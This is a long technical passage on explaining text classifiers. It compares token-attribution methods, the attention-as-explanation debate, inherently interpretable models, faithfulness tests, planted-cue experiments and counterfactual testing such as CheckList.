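| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | Cost for *n* tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −1.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | *n* + 1 runs |
| Gradient (length) | 1.8 | 0.6 | Not meaningful | One run forwards, one backwards |
| Gradient times input | −1.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | One run forwards, one backwards |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
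| LIME, equal weights | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8, plus a constant of 0.4 | One run per version, often thousands |
| Shapley values | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 2<sup>*n*</sup> runs if exact |

All of these numbers are valid, but they measure different things. Removal measures the effect of "good" in this phrase, where "not" precedes it. Shapley values average that effect with the effect of "good" on its own. Someone who wants to know whether a model relies on an actor's name in a particular review needs a method close to removal, which leaves the rest of the review unchanged. When several words carry the same evidence, as in "Vance is superb", Shapley values are more informative because they give "Vance" and "superb" 0.5 each.

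Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores here because both divide the interaction equally, but they can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs start at 0, and one rises to 1 while the other rises to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to the input that rises to 1, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

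On real sentences, scoring methods can disagree about the words that matter for finding spurious cues. Bastings and colleagues show four methods applied to the same BERT prediction on a sentence from SST-2. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence under the gradient method, the lowest under LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

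### Settings that change the scores

The baseline can change a word's score even when the method stays the same. If the model scored the empty text +0.4 instead of 0, the Shapley value of "good" would fall from +0.2 to zero, even with the same outputs for all real texts. Removal scores would not change, because for a two-word phrase they never use the empty text. For BERT, the usual baselines include a vector of zeros, the mask token and the padding token that fills up short texts.

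Another choice is whether to explain a logit or a probability. With two labels and a single score, switching to probabilities multiplies every gradient at a given point by the same number, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Integrated gradients combines gradients from many points with different multipliers, so the ranking can change. Nguyen compared explanations of the logit, probability and log probability of the same answer token in a language model. The rank correlations between the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

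For prompted language models, researchers must also decide which tokens to score. When Nguyen scored every token in the model's input, the question received 25% of the total, the system prompt 10%, the words the model had already generated 29%, and the chat formatting markers 36%. The question's share understates its influence, because the generated words also depended on it. The same problem would arise for a sentiment classifier that writes a few sentences of reasoning before its label.

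### Scores for pairs of words

All of the methods so far have to assign the interaction in "not good" to single words. A pair score reports it separately:

$$I(\text{not},\text{good}) = F(\text{not good}) - F(\text{not}) - F(\text{good}) + F(\text{empty})$$

This gives −0.8 + 0.2 − 1 + 0 = −1.6. An explanation that scores "not" at −0.2, "good" at +1 and the pair at −1.6 matches the model on all four texts. Adding half of the pair score to each word's score gives the earlier Shapley values, and adding all of it gives the earlier removal scores.

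In longer texts the pair score can depend on the other words. The Shapley interaction index, a generalisation of the Shapley value, averages it over the sets *S* of remaining words:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i,j\}) - F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S\cup\{j\}) + F(S)\big]$$

The average can mislead in the same way as a score for one word. In "not only good", the word "only" cancels the negation. If the pair score for "not" and "good" is −1.6 without "only" and 0 with it, the index averages them to −0.8, which matches neither case. A score for all three words would correct this, but a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, too many to read. Pair scores are therefore most useful when a developer already suspects a particular combination, such as "7" and "10" in a film rating.

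### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are convenient to use as importance scores because the model already computes them, they are never negative, and they add up to one. But a weight measures only how much the vector at one position contributes to a weighted average, which may differ from how much the word at that position affects the prediction. The vector at "good" may already contain information from "not", and later parts of the network may make little use of the average.

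Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights explain predictions. Their main model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, here in both directions. It produces a vector *h<sub>t</sub>* at each word, combines the vectors with attention weights *α<sub>t</sub>*, and computes the output from the result:

$$h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot h}}$$

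Here *θ* is a list of learned weights. They argued that if attention explained the output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different outputs.

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with gradients or leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On the Stanford sentences, attention had an average correlation of about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. On IMDB, the figures were about 0.37 and 0.30. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before combining them, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.69 on the Stanford sentences and 0.65 on IMDB, which suggests that mixing information between words is partly responsible for the low agreement.

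They then changed the attention weights by hand and kept the rest of the network the same. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the probability of a positive label at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random changed it by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their second experiment. The network learns to compute attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each review without showing that any model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

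They began by training networks with equal attention weights on every word. F1, a score that accounts for both missed positives and false positives, fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on the Stanford sentences. Attention contributed little to these models, so the small effect of changing it is not surprising.

Next they trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked on IMDB, where the new model had an F1 of 0.906 and its attention differed from the original's by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. Alternative weights therefore do exist, although they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had set by hand.

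Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a small network that processes each word without its context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention weights. The original weights evidently identify words that are useful for the task, but this does not show that the model's output depended on those words, which someone looking for a spurious cue needs to know. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone who expects attention to give the only faithful explanation.

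Other work also supports caution about attention weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and found that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance, and that gradient-based rankings often do better. A review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes tests across many tasks in which attention agreed with other measures for pairs of texts but was not faithful for single texts, as in sentiment classification. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several fixes, such as accounting for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. It also cites researchers who doubt that the fixes are worth the effort when other importance scores already exist.

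The dispute has since extended to generative models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small language models' attention to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16% to 24%. Predictions mostly stayed the same or got slightly worse. This is weak evidence because the models had at most 3 billion parameters, some results rest on two runs, and none concerns sentiment.

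Researchers still use attention, but more carefully. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It uses attention over sentences as a partial explanation and checks this explanation by removing the most attended sentences. This is a reasonable use of attention because the weights help identify which sentences to test, and removing those sentences provides evidence of whether they affect the prediction.

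### Models built to be explainable

Instead of explaining a finished network, developers can design one whose output divides exactly into contributions from its tokens. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, did this with BERT and two related encoders. For any particular text, an ordinary network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs plus a remainder from its bias terms, which are constants that belong to no token. Wang and colleagues removed the bias terms and replaced each ordinary linear step, *w* · *x* + *b*, with

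$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

where *ŵ* is *w* rescaled to length one. The cosine is near 1 or −1 when the input and the weights lie along the same line, and near 0 when they are unrelated. With *B* = 1.5, the value in their main experiments, a cosine of 0.9 leaves 95% of the output and a cosine of 0.1 leaves 32%. Training therefore favours weights that closely match relevant patterns, and irrelevant words contribute less. After fine-tuning, the contributions of the tokens add up to the logit.

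This design lowered accuracy on IMDB from 94.06% to 89.85%. Twenty extra rounds of training on unlabelled text before fine-tuning raised it to 91.75%. On news topics and hate speech, accuracy fell by only about one point.

Wang and colleagues judged the scores with three tests. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted label's probability after masking the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. In the pointing game, the researchers join pieces of texts with different labels and measure how much of the positive score for each label falls on the right piece. The results for IMDB, in percentage points for the first two tests and per cent for the third, were:

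| Model and scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, attention | 26.8 | 14.6 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary BERT, gradient times input | 18.3 | 17.0 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary BERT, LIME | 51.5 | 6.1 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary BERT, sampled Shapley values | 58.3 | 2.4 | 71.3 |
| B-cos BERT, LIME | 70.1 | −1.6 | 60.0 |
| B-cos BERT, its own contributions | 75.3 | −3.0 | 70.3 |

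The model's own contributions did best on the first two tests and about as well as Shapley values on the third. Part of the improvement comes from the model rather than the scores, since LIME's comprehensiveness also rose by almost 19 points on the B-cos version. Computing the contributions for 100 IMDB reviews took 0.08 seconds, compared with 6.8 for LIME and 37 for sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT. In a separate study, five annotators who rated explanations of 50 news and hate-speech texts found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more.

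Word contributions can add up exactly to a network's score and still divide an interaction between words in different ways. A network could compute the score for "not good" by giving "not" a fixed weight of −0.2 and letting "not" lower the weight of "good" from 1 to −0.6. It could also keep "good" at 1 and let "good" lower the weight of "not" to −1.8. Both versions give −0.8, but "good" contributes −0.6 in the first and +1 in the second. The contributions accurately describe the network's arithmetic, but finding out what would happen without "not" still requires testing an edited text.

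An explainable model does not necessarily rely on better evidence. In the hate-speech data, 49% of the test texts containing the word "black" had the positive label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, the B-cos model with *B* = 1.5 to 57%, and one with *B* = 2.5 to 74%. The B-cos design made this over-prediction worse, though Wang and colleagues point out that clearer explanations make such a fault easier to find.

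*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and comes from the company Guide Labs. Its training included filling in masked tokens, so text with masked words is familiar input, which addresses Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to removal. A layer near the output also divides each logit exactly into contributions from concepts and a remainder. The model's average benchmark result was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Token scores are still approximate, because when Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a version of Steerling-8B, 13% of the output change remained unexplained after 2,048 steps.

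## Whether importance scores show what the model used

The classifier may have relied on the actor's name in the Vance review even if a heatmap highlights "fell asleep." Such a heatmap looks right because most people would point to the same words. To find out whether importance scores match what a model computed, researchers need a test that does not depend on how sensible the scores look.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

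*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its prediction. If a classifier relied on the name "Vance", a heatmap that highlights the name is faithful but looks odd, while one that highlights "fell asleep" is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation as the model's real reasoning.

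Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who could tell how the model works would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with words that people have marked as important is not a valid test either, because the model may have used other words, especially when it made a mistake. If an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is still weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn which predictions to reject, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works.

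They found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar texts if and only if its reasoning is similar. The explanation should therefore change little when the text and the output change little.
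- Some parts of a text matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the most important parts should therefore change the output.

All three assumptions can fail. The phrase "not good" violates the third, because the effect of each word depends on the other. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so with enough searching, someone can nearly always find a text on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of texts, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful in general.

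### Deletion tests

The most common tests use the third assumption. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) standardised two of them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for text *x*, and let *r* be the tokens with the highest importance scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

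where *x* \ *r* is the text without those tokens. These are the measures that Wang and colleagues used for B-cos BERT, and high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better. To avoid choosing a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

The two measures can disagree when more than one word carries the same evidence. The earlier model outputs 1 if a review contains "Vance" or "superb". If *r* is "Vance" in "Vance is superb", sufficiency is 0, which is ideal, because "Vance" alone produces an output of 1. Comprehensiveness is also 0, which is poor, because "superb" keeps the output at 1 after "Vance" is removed, so the removal misses the cue.

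On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared three kinds of scores from a network that combined BERT with a recurrent layer. They also measured how well each ranking agreed with the words people marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
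| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's scores matched people's judgments hardly better than random scores did, yet LIME did best on both deletion tests. Attention's highlights looked the most reasonable, so someone choosing a method on that basis would have picked attention over LIME.

Importance scores can do only slightly better than random scores. Li, He and colleagues (2023) rescaled the two measures in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* so that higher is better for both. For an ordinary transformer classifier on IMDB, integrated gradients got 0.36 for sufficiency and 0.24 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.32 and 0.16 for random scores. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients did better, at 0.55 and 0.48.

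### Are texts with missing words a fair test?

In a deletion test, the output may change only because the model was never trained on texts with words missing, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised about removing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness. The definition requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a given tolerance, and that the model was trained on texts with such changes. A model often trained on masked text can meet the second condition, but most classifiers can't.

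Experiments by Bastings and colleagues suggest that the way a test removes words matters. In almost all settings, LIME identified important tokens in BERT more accurately when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it used the mask token. The researchers suspect that this is because fine-tuning had adjusted the unknown-word token but never used the mask token. Deleting words worked worse on average than replacing them.

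Retraining the model on texts with the words removed would make such texts familiar, but the result would describe the retrained model rather than the original one, which is the one that needs explaining.

Deletion tests also treat a token that barely made the top 10% the same as the token with the highest score. *Noiser* (2025) uses a softer test, which randomly masks parts of each token's vector in proportion to its score. But under this test, a method that gives many tokens high scores removes more information than one that gives only a few tokens high scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the amount of information each method is expected to remove.

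For language models that write several sentences, Nguyen recommends altering only the tokens under study, keeping the rest fixed, and measuring how probable the original answer still is. Having the model write a new answer after each deletion would test something else.

Researchers still rank explanation methods by deleting the inputs each method scores as important. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, presents a method that traces influence through the text a model generates. On two datasets, the method beat the simpler alternative in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, by 11% on average. Those comparisons assume that removing important inputs makes the original output less probable.

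Other tests can favour a method by design. Some researchers check whether the scores add up to the change in output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that integrated gradients and similar methods pass this test automatically, because completeness guarantees it.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applies explanation methods to models that should have learned no connection between the labels and particular words or positions. If a method keeps favouring certain words or positions in such a model, the preference probably comes from the method. This research has not produced an agreed test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

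### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues avoid relying on deletion by creating models whose most important tokens they know in advance. Their protocol has five steps:

1. Choose a type of cue and invent tokens for it that do not occur in the data.
2. Copy some of the original texts, insert the cue at random positions, and let the cue decide the label, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
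3. Train one model on the mixed data and a control model of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain a cue. The first model should be close to 100% accurate, and the control should be at 50%.
5. Apply each explanation method to the first model and check whether the cue tokens have the highest scores.

The fourth step justifies treating the cue as the right answer. The control scores 50%, so what it learned from ordinary reviews doesn't help it predict these labels, and the other model's accuracy must come from the cue. Over nine test sets, the models with planted cues averaged 99.9% and never fell below 99.7%, while all the controls got 50%. Learning the cue lowered accuracy on the original test data by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the cue types.

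Bastings and colleagues planted three types of cue. In the first, a single token decides the label. In the second, called token in context, a token decides the label only if a second token is also present. In the third, an ordered pair, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The last two types imitate cues such as "3 out of 10", where no single token is enough and the order matters. For these two types, they also inserted one of the two tokens alone into some original texts without changing the labels, to make the models less likely to treat texts with planted cues as a separate kind of text.

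They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on SST-2, IMDB and a set of toxic comments. Precision is the share of cue tokens among the top-scoring token, or among the top two for cues made of two tokens. The results for the sentiment datasets were:

| Model and scores | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
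| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients from mask token | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
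| LSTM, integrated gradients from zero | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Length here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The integrated gradients rows show attributions for logits, and the LIME rows are based on 3,000 altered versions of each text.

For BERT, gradient length was clearly the best guide, with precision between 0.87 and 1.00 across all three datasets. Gradient times input often missed even a single token that fully determined the label. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token cue, while gradient length had a precision of only about 0.5 on two-token cues, which is what a method would get if it always found one token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total, make its gradients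 less noisy, but they did not test this.

Details that papers often omit made a large difference. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, perhaps because positive and negative numbers cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token cues in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. For integrated gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from zero to the mask token raised precision on single-token SST-2 cues from 0.29 to 0.71, but using 1,000 steps instead of 100 barely helped.

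These results come from one training run per model, and the planted cues were more regular than most real ones. An actor's name that slightly favours a positive label may be harder to find than an invented token that always determines it. Developers of other models can still use the protocol by planting a type of cue that worries them in their own data and checking which method detects it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

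Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer usually doesn't and may not recognise a spurious cue even when a heatmap highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but they used images, so their results apply to text only by analogy.

The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and identifying dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and the researchers added each one to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. They counted a model as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

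Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps from four gradient-based methods, using a visual similarity measure that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the heatmaps of models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map highlighting only the tag. These methods can therefore confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. They did much worse with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

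Someone who does not suspect the tag would probably look at ordinary X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues used such X-rays to compare the heatmaps of models that relied on the tag with those of normal models, reasoning that very similar heatmaps would give no warning. They concluded that the methods do not reveal unknown cues, but their evidence is less clear than this conclusion implies. One method had a similarity of 0.75, but the other three had 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers classify as weak, so the heatmaps from those three did differ between the models. However, a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison, and a heatmap of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight the tag.

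False alarms were also common. When normal models received dog pictures with the tag added, their heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map for the tag, although these models did not rely on the tag. If the same happens in text, a high score for "Vance" would be a reason to test whether the classifier uses the name, but not proof that it does.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a spurious cue and participants had not been warned about such cues, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three types of explanation. After a warning, only people who saw scores for whole concepts, such as the presence of stripes, tended to reject the classifier, with a median rating of 2. The median for people who saw heatmaps was still 3.

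*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues. It too compares explanations from models with and without the cue, so a developer with only one model might not notice the differences it measures.

A review's length or subject is a cue similar to the blurred background in an image. It is spread over many words, so no single token represents it. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

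### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software may not solve these problems, because some importance scores do not contain the information that people want from them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual software version of Shapley values, have both properties.

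For a model with a single input, completeness fixes the score at *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), where *x* is the actual input and *x′* is the baseline. The score depends only on the outputs at these two points, but the user wants to know how the model behaves near *x*. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.8 and then stays flat, the score is 1, although small changes around the actual input have no effect. If the output instead falls from 0 to −1 over the same range and then climbs steeply through 0 at the actual input, the score is 0, although the output is very sensitive to small changes there.

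The theorem generalises this example. A user has two hypotheses about how the model responds when one feature changes within a certain distance of its current value, such as "the output stays the same" and "the output changes". The user sees the importance scores and chooses one. Let specificity be the guaranteed probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any rule based only on complete and linear scores,

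$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing does as well as an importance score at deciding between the two hypotheses. The proof shows that any score can occur with any model behaviour on inputs close to the text, so a score cannot rule out either hypothesis.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The possible models must also include piecewise linear functions with the required behaviour, which neural networks can represent. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply, and most methods give the right answer.

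The guarantees also cover the worst case over all possible models, and a trained network may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this possibility in two ways. They proved that even for a simple family of curves with one randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the direction of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

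None of these experiments used text, and the theorem covers discrete features only if they can take more than a few values, so it does not apply to words marked only as present or absent. A related error can still occur with text. For example, the positive Shapley value of "good" in "not good" could lead someone to think that the word makes the phrase more positive, when it makes the phrase more negative.

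Other approaches remain possible. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly identifies sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than a rate *L*, and that the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ. Testing *n* random values then never raises a false alarm, and it detects the effect with probability

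$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the fraction in brackets is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together, and an example with ten features takes about 20,000. But a question about one actor's name takes far fewer runs to answer, because a developer can try other names in its place.

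### Explanations from retrained models

Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed controls these choices. Two classifiers that differ only in their seed can be equally accurate but have different explanations.

Li and colleagues trained the same classifier from four starting points and compared the top 25% of tokens in each explanation. They measured overlap by dividing the number of tokens that two explanations shared by the number that appeared in either. For ordinary models, the overlap was between 0.33 and 0.44, which means that two explanations had roughly 50% to 60% of their top tokens in common, compared with 25% for random choices. Training the models to be less sensitive to small changes in the input and to attend to high-scoring tokens raised the overlap to between 0.41 and 0.56. The experiment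 used only one explanation method, attention multiplied by its gradient.

*Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* (Bogaert, 2025) found the same problem with another method, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. It tested versions of CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, that separated news reports from opinion pieces. Explanations for models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy often highlighted substantially different words. Text structure and task difficulty affected how much the explanations varied. Reducing the importance scores to a few levels, similar to human annotators' marks, brought the variation closer to that between people.

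Some of this instability is unavoidable when features carry overlapping information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. If the name "Vance" and the word "superb" always occur together in the training reviews, the model may give more weight to "Vance" after one training run and to "superb" after another. The ranking must then change between the two models, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two words tied.

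Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and treats interchangeable features as tied. Because the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, a company cannot use it to determine whether the one classifier it uses relies on "Vance".

A method is therefore not always at fault when it explains equally accurate models differently, though some tests assume it is. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a test by Ding and Koehn that trains a smaller model to imitate the original and counts a method as more faithful if its scores for the two models agree. The test relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's first assumption, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. But if one model uses the name "Vance" and the other uses "superb", a faithful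 method should produce different scores for the two models. Replacing the name in a review and running both models would show whether they differ in this way.

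## Editing the text to test reliance and brittleness

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the name "Vance" can replace it with another name and rerun the classifier. This is a counterfactual edit, a small change that alters one property of a text and ideally leaves the rest alone. With the made-up weights of the word-count model, replacing "Vance" with a surname of zero weight lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.574 to 0.426, so the label becomes negative. The name was the only difference between the two reviews, so it must have caused the change.

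Editing a review tests a classifier's reliance on a name more directly than an importance score does. Importance scores come from gradients, blended embeddings or texts with missing words, so a person has to infer from them how the model would treat an ordinary review. An edited review is still an ordinary review, and the developer can see how the model labels it. If changing the name changes the label, the developer knows that at least one of the two labels is wrong, even without knowing which.

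Edits can show that the output depends on the name, but not how the network uses it. An edit that leaves the label unchanged is also weaker evidence than one that changes it. For example, the earlier model outputs 1 if a review contains either "Vance" or "superb", so replacing "Vance" changes its output only in reviews without "superb".

### What an edit must hold fixed

Let *x* be the original text, *x′* the edited text and *y* the label that the cue predicts. The effect of the edit is

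$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

which is −0.149 in the Vance example. This number measures reliance on the name only if the edit changes nothing else that the model responds to. The right label has to stay the same, and so do the grammar and any other cues. Replacing "Nora Vance" with "Tom Hale" also changes the actor's apparent gender, which could explain some of the effect.

The substitute can have its own effect. A surname with a weight of −0.6 would lower the probability to 0.289, and the new name would cause almost half of that drop. Averaging over many substitutes reduces this problem.

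Other edits change the sentiment and keep the suspected cue. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, divide a text's features into robust ones, which determine the right label, and spurious ones. An ideal edit changes all the robust features and nothing else. Real edits often change only some of them, for example when editors rely on simple patterns. An editor who always swaps an adjective for its opposite would never test whether a classifier understands a complaint such as "I fell asleep".

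### CheckList's three types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a testing method modelled on software engineering. The tester lists abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces many of them at once, including "I didn't love the food".
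- An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the output, such as changing a person's name in a tweet to an airline. The model fails if its label changes and the probability shifts by more than 0.1, so tiny shifts in borderline cases don't count.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive, so the model fails if the score rises by more than 0.1.

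The last two types need no labelled texts, because they compare a model's outputs on two versions of the same text.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. The table shows some of the failure rates as percentages.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
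|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Invariance: change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Functionality: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
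| Functionality: "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |

The tests with names and locations give direct evidence of reliance. Google's service changed its label for about one tweet in seven when only a person's name changed. The functionality tests are harder to interpret, because they show that a model lacks an ability without showing what it does instead. BERT's failures on the "awful" sentences are consistent with a rule that "awful" means negative, but also with an inability to interpret a short clause at the end.

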